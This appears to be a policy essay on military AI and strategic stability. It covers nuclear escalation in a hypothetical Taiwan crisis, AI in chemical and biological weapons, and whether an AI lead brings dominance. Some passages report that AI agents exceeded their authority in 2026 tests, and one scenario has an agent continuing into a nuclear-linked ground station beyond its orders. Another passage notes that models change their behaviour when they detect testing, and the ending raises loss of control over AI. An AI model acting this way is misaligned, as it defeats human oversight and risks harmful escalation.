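A conventional war could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States was destroying their nuclear force, even if American commanders only wanted to protect their ships. This could happen without any AI in either country's nuclear command system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers worry so much about AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. International talks on autonomous weapons have paid much less attention to nuclear risks than to violations of the laws of war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*.

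In a 2021 position paper, the Chinese government warned that military AI could lead to "strategic miscalculation" and the "escalation of conflicts" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Escalation is inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but does not realise how serious the act will look to its rival. It is accidental when nobody intended the act, such as when a software fault makes a drone open fire.

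### Missiles, satellites and networks with two uses

Much of the danger comes from entanglement, the sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional missions. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. Conventionally armed DF-26s threaten American ships and the base on Guam, so American forces would want to destroy the launchers early in a war over Taiwan. If a third of the launchers have a nuclear mission and nobody can tell which, destroying three at random gives a 70 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher, and destroying ten gives a 98 per cent chance. China could avoid this by basing its nuclear launchers separately, but then an attacker would know where to find them.

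Satellites cause the same problem. If China jammed an American communications satellite to isolate a group of warships, it might also cut one of the routes for a nuclear launch order. Jiang (2026) describes the Chinese side of this worry in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, warning that in a crisis the United States could quickly turn Starlink, a commercial network planned to have 40,000 satellites, to military use and even equip it with lasers or jammers. Such weapons can have temporary effects that are hard to trace, so a government might use them to probe its opponent. The opponent would then have to guess whether a satellite that stopped working had malfunctioned or had been attacked at the start of a war.

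*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command networks. Shanahan writes that even the fullest descriptions of NC3 leave out a "staggering number" of other networks, platforms and sensors. If Americans find it hard to list everything that matters to their nuclear command, Chinese planners would struggle to avoid hitting some of it by mistake.

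### A crisis over Taiwan

Suppose China blockades Taiwan and a conventional war begins. American software searches satellite and drone images and labels a vehicle in eastern China as a DF-26 launcher preparing to fire at an aircraft carrier. An officer has two minutes before the launcher fires or moves. He checks the picture, which does show a launcher, and approves a strike. The launcher belongs to a nuclear unit, but the software did not identify it as nuclear and the officer does not know.

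That night American aircraft also destroy a radar that helps aim anti-ship missiles and is also part of China's missile warning system. American jamming then breaks a radio link that conventional and nuclear units share. Chinese officials hear about these losses one at a time. Suppose they began the night thinking there was a 5 per cent chance that the United States meant to destroy their nuclear force, and that each loss is three times as likely if the United States means to do so than if it does not. Their estimate should then rise as follows.

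| Losses so far | Chance of an attack on the nuclear force |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Launcher | 14% |
| Launcher and radar | 32% |
| Launcher, radar and radio link | 59% |

The last two figures are too high if all three losses follow from a single American decision to protect the carriers. In that case, the loss of the radar and the radio link adds almost no new evidence, and the right figure stays close to 14 per cent. But Chinese officials could make that correction only if they knew the American plan.

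As a precaution, they order crews to fetch nuclear warheads from the depots and disperse the launchers. American satellites see the convoys, and software correctly reports that China is readying nuclear weapons. To an American analyst who doesn't know about the nuclear launcher, it looks as if China is preparing to use nuclear weapons because it is losing a conventional battle.

The two governments might still clear this up by talking, but automated defences could act first. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a wargame in which the commander of a Chinese naval force asked to switch on an AI hub that would coordinate the defences of every ship in the region and fire at threats, because there were too many ships and aircraft for commanders to track. Suppose a similar hub in our scenario mistakes an American patrol aircraft for an attacker and shoots it down. The automatic defences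 of nearby American ships then fire at Chinese drones that come too close. Within minutes, a dozen people are dead without either government having ordered any of the shots.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists such "flash wars" among the dangers people expect from military AI. Navies have used automatic air defences for decades, but only under narrow conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns about proposals to extend autonomous targeting to ground combat and cities, because nobody can reliably predict how trained software will behave in conditions unlike its training.

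The last step in the scenario, in which Chinese leaders use a nuclear weapon, is the least likely. Losing one launcher would barely reduce China's ability to retaliate, and the hours it takes to move warheads would give officials time to talk. But China might not keep its no-first-use pledge after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. AI makes the early steps faster and more likely, but people would still make the final decision.

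### Intrusions into nuclear networks

*Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of papers from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warns that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published the papers in September 2026 as part of a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019.

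Sisson is concerned about who would be responsible for such an intrusion. The country under attack might not be able to tell whether someone had deliberately ordered it or whether the AI system had malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been taken over by a third party. In tests during 2026, AI agents exceeded their authority and reached real computer systems. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, sees a growing gap between the authority a commander holds and what an AI system can do by itself.

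Jiang's paper also describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. It would be hard to slow this exchange by requiring a person to approve each response. An article published in December 2020 by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan argues that defenders in cyber and electronic warfare have to let machines react by themselves because the attacker's programs work at machine speed.

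A cyber operation against conventional forces could become a nuclear crisis. Suppose an American AI agent has orders to copy files from the network of a conventional Chinese missile brigade. It finds a password that also opens a satellite ground station, and continues there because it has no instructions to stop. The station also relays messages to nuclear units. Chinese software detects the agent, disconnects the station and attacks the computer the agent is working from. Officials in Beijing now have a foreign program in a nuclear network and have lost contact with some of their missile crews. They may not realise that their own software cut the connection, and American officials may not know that the agent left the brigade's network.

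The Chinese officials would also struggle to tell spying from sabotage. An intruder who can read messages on a server can often delete or alter them, so the same break-in could be the start of either. An American denial might not help much. Jiang wrote in an earlier brief that the two countries have very little trust in each other on cybersecurity. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that, since 2022, the US National Security Agency had been attacking the centre that keeps China's official time. The United States has also accused China of several hacking campaigns. Chinese strategists also connect American cyber operations with left-of-launch plans, which aim to stop missiles before they are fired.

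The warning about nuclear networks predates current AI systems. Jiang recalls that the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment published a joint report on it in 2021, but that official policy did not reflect the report's points. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals, which include a hotline and limits on attacking nuclear networks.

This danger is probably smaller for the core of a nuclear command system than for the equipment around it. If a state isolates its launch network, an AI agent cannot easily enter it by mistake. Ground stations, commercial satellites and shared communications lines are easier to reach, and an attacker may have good reason to target them in a conventional conflict.

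### The 2020 RAND wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might change a conventional conflict. The game was set in a future where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed many such systems. The Sasakawa article describes the moves made in the game.

After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack to disconnect a Chinese aircraft carrier from the AI that advised China's commanders. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. American and Japanese ships then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. Next, on the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade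 failed, and the American players could not see the point of it.

China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan hunted the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew with casualties. When the game ended, the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

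RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, though, people seem to have had time to think before taking the most serious steps. Misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. China may have thought sinking an empty ship carried little risk, while its opponents saw a campaign they had to stop.

The fully automatic missile defences in the game provoked no reaction, which also suggests that autonomy is not always alarming. Players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. But this was one exploratory game, and according to the Sasakawa account nobody used a nuclear weapon, so it is better evidence of how a conventional war might grow than of how it might turn nuclear.

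### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The American and Israeli war against Iran has since provided real evidence. The bombing killed Iran's supreme leader along with many members of its security cabinet and the command of the Revolutionary Guards, and severely damaged the country's ability to produce missiles. The New Republic credits AI-powered intelligence with much of the attacks' precision, which fits the reports of how quickly commanders got information from the Maven system. It is unclear how much of the success came from AI rather than from spies, intercepted calls or control of the air.

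Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. China's leaders control a nuclear arsenal, so such a campaign against them would be an attack on nuclear command, whatever its purpose. Jiang's brief reports that some experts already believe AI could make it possible to kill a country's leaders too quickly for it to retaliate. A government that believed this would have a reason to strike first.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in Iran. China is much better defended than Iran, so the war there is weak evidence of what the United States could do to the Chinese leadership. But it does make Chinese officials more likely to see an American strike on a military headquarters as the start of a larger attack.

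### Why AI might prevent escalation

According to the Sasakawa article, RAND judged escalation less likely when people make most of the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. If a drone is shot down over the Taiwan Strait, for example, no crew dies, and the president may find it easier to wait a day for the facts before responding. RAND found escalation more likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire.

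The same tolerance for drone losses may encourage attacks, as it seems to have done in the wargame. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a crewed aircraft leads to retaliation 10 per cent of the time and losing a drone 2 per cent. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones would then reduce the risk of retaliation only if the opponent shot down fewer than about five drones for every crewed aircraft it would otherwise have shot down.

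Better information could prevent some mistakes. Suppose American forces face 30 DF-26 launchers, ten of them nuclear, and have software that identifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. If they spare every launcher marked as nuclear, they will destroy on average 18 conventional launchers and one nuclear launcher, instead of all ten nuclear launchers. They would still have a 65 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher. However, the pattern of strikes might reassure Chinese officials, because an attacker who wanted to disarm China would not spare nine nuclear launchers.

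There is little public evidence that AI has this calming effect. The New Republic reports that officials of Rhombus Power, an American company, claim its AI helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was harmless, although it could have looked like nuclear preparations. The company sells this technology, so the claim needs independent confirmation. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were right. An error rate of 22 per cent seems far too high for judging whether a rival is preparing nuclear weapons, though the overall rate does not show how accurate the product was on that question.

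Leaders with better information might also take more risks. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) discusses the theory that nuclear weapons deter all-out war but make smaller wars more likely, because each side trusts the other not to go too far. Johnson doubts that this trust is safe, and uses two fictional Taiwan crises to show how a limited war could end in nuclear use, though they cannot show how likely that is. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that better brakes would not make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster. Johnson expects AI in nuclear command systems to encourage risk-taking in the same way.

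*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* is less pessimistic. It argues that warnings about AI generally make strong negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty, and that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. Jiang similarly thinks deterrence will keep working as long as each side can reliably retaliate. If they are right, China's nuclear build-up could make this kind of escalation less likely, even as it alarms the United States.

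## AI and chemical and biological weapons

No state openly threatens to retaliate with chemical or biological weapons, because no state admits to having any. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons and toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of any poisonous chemical as a weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical stockpiles that the convention's members had declared.

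AI matters for chemical and biological weapons mainly in research and production, and later in detecting an attack and working out who was responsible. No government has disclosed a command system for these weapons in which AI could be used. The work takes days or years, and a leader would not have to decide within half an hour whether a warning was real. A disease outbreak also raises a doubt that a large missile attack would not, because the outbreak may be natural or the result of a laboratory accident.

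### What is known about state programmes

Most public claims about current programmes come from the US government, which is not a neutral observer. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) published its findings on other countries' compliance with arms control treaties during 2024. The table compares its findings on biological weapons with what each government has acknowledged. The entry on China's chemical programme comes from the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

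| State | What the government has acknowledged | What the United States alleges |
|---|---|---|
| China | A small former chemical weapons programme, since dismantled; no biological programme at any time | An offensive biological programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s; recent military toxin research that raises concerns |
| Russia | The Soviet biological programme, which Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 | An offensive biological programme that continues today |
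| North Korea | Nothing; its only declaration, in 1990, had nothing to report | A national offensive biological programme |
| Iran | Some defensive studies | Continued intention to research biological weapons |

The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but says only that China's and Iran's activities raise concerns. It lacks the information to tell whether China eliminated its old biological weapons programme. China's account of its chemical weapons programme is better supported, since the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections by 2024 to verify that the programme was gone.

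In a newer chemical allegation, a separate State Department report quoted by The Washington Times (2025) says that scientists at a Chinese military institute "have expressed interest" in military uses of pharmaceutical-based agents, which are drugs that could incapacitate or kill people. Such interest is much weaker evidence of a weapons program than a factory or a stockpile would be.

China and Russia reject the American charges. When an earlier edition of the compliance report questioned China's nuclear testing, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman accused the United States of "fabricating" such issues, according to The Dispatch's *State Department Report Highlights World's Deadliest Weapons*. In 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity, which both denied (Arms Control Today, 2024). Russia is renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad where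 the Soviet Union once turned viruses into weapons. The State Department considers this a serious concern, but defensive research would also require secure virus laboratories.

In its biological findings, the State Department mentions AI only in connection with China, which it says "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work with possible weapons applications. The Washington Times went further, reporting that China "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort". Almost any country with trained biologists could use public AI tools. The unclassified findings do not show that China or any other country is using AI in a weapons programme, though a country doing so would presumably try to hide it.

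### How much AI helps

Early concern about AI and chemical weapons drew heavily on a 2022 study by Urbina and colleagues, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their software proposed about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not make any of them, and turning a predicted poison into a usable weapon would take much more work. States have had effective nerve agents for decades, so a list of new candidates would not solve their main difficulties.

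In the best experiment so far on AI assistance in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without language models. On the main outcome, 5.2 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had ten or fewer participants.

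The trial found no benefit from AI, but it could easily have missed one. The percentages correspond to four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from these numbers runs from a reduction in the success rate of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7. AI could therefore have doubled the novices' chance of success without the trial detecting it.

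Poor advice seems to have been part of the problem, along with a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts from the trial and found that the models were frequently wrong, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

The result is even weaker evidence about a state with trained staff. An experienced scientist might spot wrong suggestions that would mislead a beginner, but would probably know most of the good ones already. AI would therefore help a state mainly if it sped up work that its experts already understood or solved a problem that they could not. It would also have to help with whatever was holding the programme back, which might be equipment rather than knowledge. The State Department thinks that China probably cannot make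 complex scientific equipment without Western innovation.

Anthropic distinguishes between helping people to make known chemical or biological weapons and helping them to make novel ones. It already puts safeguards on its strongest models because of the first danger. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These are a developer's assessments of its own product, and they concern what a model could do rather than what any government has done with it.

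The evidence that AI can design new biological material is stronger. According to Homeland Security News Wire, King and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of them worked in experiments. Their aim was medical, and a mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural one. The result makes it harder to dismiss the possibility of novel weapons on the grounds that AI has so far only repeated what scientists know, though it does not show that AI could design a virus that would spread among people.

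### Could suspicion lead to a race?

The Biological Weapons Convention allows research on dangerous germs for protective or other peaceful purposes, but bans types and quantities of germs that those purposes don't justify. Whether an activity is legal therefore often depends on the reason for it. A laboratory growing anthrax to test a vaccine may look much like one starting a weapons programme, so even defensive research could contribute to a security dilemma.

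AI could make the problem worse, because outsiders cannot see what a biologist has asked a computer to design. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026), citing a Washington Post article, reports that the Pentagon is using AI to analyse billions of possible changes to antibodies to prepare for pandemics and biological attacks. A suspicious Chinese official might ask which viruses the Americans were preparing for, and whether they were also designing them. American officials have similar fears about China. The Washington Times reports that a Chinese military textbook discusses possible attacks on particular ethnic groups, though this does not show that anyone is working on a weapon for such attacks.

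The Cold War partly supports this fear. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty in 1975 but kept a secret offensive programme. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their former sites in 1991. Suspicion may therefore have helped to sustain the Soviet programme. But it did not produce an arms race, because the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and did not return to them even after it formally accused the Soviet Union of cheating in 1984.

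A government doesn't need biological weapons to defend against or deter a biological attack. It can stockpile vaccines and masks, and the United States and China could both threaten nuclear retaliation. A contagious disease might also spread to the attacker's own troops and cities. It would act too slowly to stop an invasion fleet, and its effects would be hard to predict. AI might make an agent's effects more predictable, but testing that prediction in people would be very difficult to hide.

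Chemical weapons are also widely seen as having little military use, but they have killed thousands of people since 1993 despite the treaty banning them, according to Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*. They are most effective against people without protective equipment, such as civilians in Syria. Poisons also suit assassins, who need only tiny amounts. Novichok, a Cold War nerve agent, nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. At the 2026 Munich Security Conference, European governments reported a use of epibatidine, a toxin from poison dart frogs, according to Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*.

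The United States and China therefore seem unlikely to race openly to build AI-designed plagues. A competition in defensive research is more plausible, and each side could mistake the other's work for preparation to attack. The danger may be greatest with toxins and incapacitating drugs, which a government could use in small amounts and deny using. The American allegations about China also mostly concern these substances.

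### AI for defence

AI could reduce the value of an attack by helping doctors recognise and treat a disease sooner. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for American investment in disease surveillance, medicines, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It also recommends using AI for attribution, or tracing an attack to its source. The commission, a group of former senior officials, thinks AI might design agents that existing methods could not trace, so investigators would need better tools.

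Attribution would matter most in a crisis. If an unfamiliar disease appeared at an American base in Japan during a confrontation over Taiwan, officials would want to know quickly whether China was responsible. Software might compare the germ's genes with thousands of known samples and find its closest relatives. But a match with a strain from a Chinese laboratory would not show who had released it or whether the release was deliberate. The best use of AI here might be to show that an outbreak was natural before either government retaliated.

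These tools also need people to run them. The White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Joe Biden's presidency and now relies on a handful, one of them part-time, according to UNN.

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the biological treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the treaty has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification. Members exchange annual declarations about their laboratories and research, but these are not legally binding. In 2024 just over 110 of the 186 members submitted one.

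The proposal had little substance. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) points out that Trump spent less than two minutes on it and that the White House published no plan. On 15 December the United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries complete their declarations, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification at the end but did not connect it with AI. The speakers avoided questions about how to test such a system or keep people's trust in it.

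Some observers still saw an opportunity. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged governments to use the political opening rather than study the details of the proposal. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings, thought DiNanno's presence showed political interest, though many aspects remained unresolved. The Trench's scepticism seems better supported, because the United States did not submit a working paper for diplomats to amend or adopt.

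Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the convention's members have not agreed to, but could help them collect and compare information. It might reveal, for instance, that a military institute was publishing papers on toxins that its government had not mentioned in its declarations.

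Someone would still have to investigate the laboratories that an AI system flagged. Suppose the system examines 10,000 laboratories, ten of which are doing prohibited work. If it correctly flags nine of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will produce about 109 suspects, of which only nine are guilty. Inspectors could visit all 109. Without inspectors, a government could publish the names of only the suspects in a rival country, and the innocent ones would have no agreed way to clear themselves. An AI system without inspections might therefore increase suspicion. It would also miss a secret laboratory that left no trace in its data.

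The treaty's members have been working on stronger rules since 2022, with little success. Their working group could not agree on a final report in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting. The draft report included a proposal for a new group to develop ways of checking compliance, possibly including legally binding ones. In August 2026 the delegates made progress on a body to advise on science and technology but remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and equipment, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes how the session ended with only a procedural report.

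The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a full review of the treaty in 2027. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, fears that even the existing chemical and biological agreements could disappear next. A small step such as having AI compare the declarations under the biological treaty would be easier to agree on than inspections, but would do much less to expose a hidden programme.

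## Whether the leader in AI would dominate other states

RedState's *Trump* (2026) reports that President Trump said on 22 September 2026, "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins," using the term he now prefers for AI. He also told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, a year after he had offered it an AI system to verify the biological weapons treaty.

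Trump made the same argument in a November interview, his first sit-down since the midterm elections according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports him saying that whoever wins this race wins, and that only the United States and China are in it. He also said that if only China had the technology, it would put the United States at "an unbelievable disadvantage", according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026).

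Other officials have made similar claims. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told AI executives at a meeting in autumn 2026 that keeping the American lead was the country's top national security priority, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Most of the reasoning behind such statements comes from writers outside government.

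### The argument in five premises

A lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought that whether anyone gained one would depend largely on how fast AI improved. If one project's AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the next project would probably still be at the human level when the first finished. If the change took years, several projects could go through it at the same time.

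Writing about the United States and China in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to the technological lead that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He thought it might overcome even nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had similar fears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but they did not recommend a race because they expected rivals to sabotage a project that was close to succeeding.

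The argument has five premises:

1. One state gains a lead in the most advanced AI.
2. Its AI speeds up AI research, which widens the lead.
3. The lead turns into military and economic power.
4. Rivals cannot copy the technology, or block its use, in time.
5. The leader can then dictate terms to every other state.

The conclusion depends on all five. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent.

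### Does AI research speed itself up?

Few people dispute that the United States is ahead, but estimates of its lead vary. Trump said in September that it was leading China "by a lot", and in November that China was "one year behind us". A one-year lead is modest at the normal pace of research, but it could matter much more if AI took over the research.

Suppose research becomes ten times as fast once a country's AI reaches a certain level. A leader that gets there 12 months before its rival will make ten years' worth of progress, at the old pace, before the rival's research speeds up too. Both then advance equally fast. The rival remains 12 months behind, but that gap now equals a decade of research at the old pace.

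| Lead in time | Gap if research is twice as fast | Gap if research is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 12 months | 2 years | 10 years |

Many researchers consider such a speed-up possible. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the long-term effects of AI, think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. These are opinions about AI that does not exist yet, and Rendall and his co-authors also cite sceptics of the whole idea.

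Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Even if this work took up 26 per cent of research time and Claude could do it instantly, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. To make research ten times as fast, a company would have to eliminate 90 per cent of the total time, which includes the weeks that chips spend on experiments and training runs.

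AI also seems to be better at programming than at judging what results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the results in both case studies. There were only two cases, and newer models may do better.

The jump from 1 to 26 per cent in six months makes it reasonable to expect some acceleration, but it is weak evidence for a tenfold speed-up and even weaker evidence for one that a single country could keep to itself.

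### From better models to more power

A country can invent a technology without gaining much from it. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity shift power between states mainly through diffusion, their spread across many industries. In a competing, older account, a country rises by dominating a few new industries and collecting most of the profits.

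Ding's strongest example is the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who could install and adapt them. Japan similarly dominated much of consumer electronics in the 1980s, while the United States used computers more widely.

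New technologies usually spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories. Their share didn't reach about half until around 1920, after owners had rebuilt their factories to suit the motors. If AI spreads like this, having the best model in 2027 may matter less for a state than having companies and armed forces that use AI everywhere in 2045.

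AI might spread faster, though, because it could help with its own adoption. In Ding's account, skilled people are the scarce resource, and an AI as capable as an engineer would make skill much less scarce. This seems the strongest reason to doubt that history is a good guide. But such an AI would still have to wait for someone to build a factory, approve a budget or trust a new system with a warship.

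For weapons, these delays may cancel much of the lead. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Suppose a new missile defence takes three years to design and another nine to test, buy, manufacture and train crews to use. If an American AI designed it overnight, the other nine years would remain. If China finished its own design a year later but needed only seven years for the rest, it would have its system in service first. China could plausibly be this much faster for some weapons, since it builds far more ships than the United States and installs more industrial robots.

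The delays matter least for software. A program that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks needs no factory, and its owner can run thousands of copies on the day it is ready. A short lead could therefore be most useful in cyber operations and intelligence. But the software can lose its value quickly, because a rival that discovers a weakness can repair it.

### How quickly rivals could respond

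The same methods that let Chinese companies follow American ones today, such as theft and training on the answers of a rival's models, would also work against a state with a much larger lead. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. In the table above, stealing a model a month after the leader finished it would cut the gap from ten years to ten months.

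A country that stole an AI model would still need chips to run it. If the United States could run five million copies of an AI researcher and China could run only one million, the United States would keep an advantage that espionage could not remove. Computing power is therefore a better basis for a lasting lead than secret knowledge, though that lead may not be permanent either. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips, then added that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

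China could also resist the leader without matching its AI. Decoys and hiding places might be enough if they left some doubt about where China's missile launchers were. China might also try to sabotage the American project first. The leader could use its advantage to sabotage rivals and stop them from catching up, but it would then be attacking a nuclear-armed state before its lead had made that safe.

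### Can anyone dictate to a nuclear power?

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think the argument fails at its last premise. They write that an AI leader, however rich or well armed, cannot impose its will on a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. To dictate terms, a government has to threaten something worse than giving in, and it must be able to carry out the threat without suffering more harm than it would accept. The United States could threaten to destroy the Chinese government, but if it tried, China might destroy Los Angeles in response.

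The political scientist James Fearon reaches the same conclusion in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He does not expect AGI to provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence, because nobody could test either in real conditions and the defender would have countermeasures such as decoys. He thinks even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear peer.

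North Korea's history supports those who doubt that the leader in AI would dominate other states. The American economy is roughly a thousand times larger than North Korea's, a wider gap than almost anyone predicts AI would open between the United States and China. For over thirty years the United States has wanted North Korea to give up nuclear weapons, yet North Korea now has several dozen. Those weapons are only part of the reason it has been able to resist, because it also has China's protection and artillery aimed at Seoul.

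However, AI might take away a nuclear state's ability to retaliate. A complete disarming strike faces severe obstacles with today's technology, but superintelligence is by definition beyond that technology. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, write that superintelligence would have powers that people have traditionally ascribed to gods. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

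Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, we cannot conceive of. Rendall and his co-authors answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are right, but this does not make dominance probable. An argument that superintelligence can do anything also implies that it could hide submarines from an attacker.

A president would also have to believe that a disarming strike would work before threatening one. If an American AI reported that it could destroy every Chinese weapon, people might be unable to follow its reasoning. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly, so good test results would not prove that the report could be trusted. The president would be risking American cities by relying on an AI whose aims nobody could fully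 check.

The five premises leave out the assumption that the leading state controls its own AI. If it does not, the AI itself might win, as Katja Grace warned. Rendall and his co-authors consider any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete".

### The American monopoly of 1945–49

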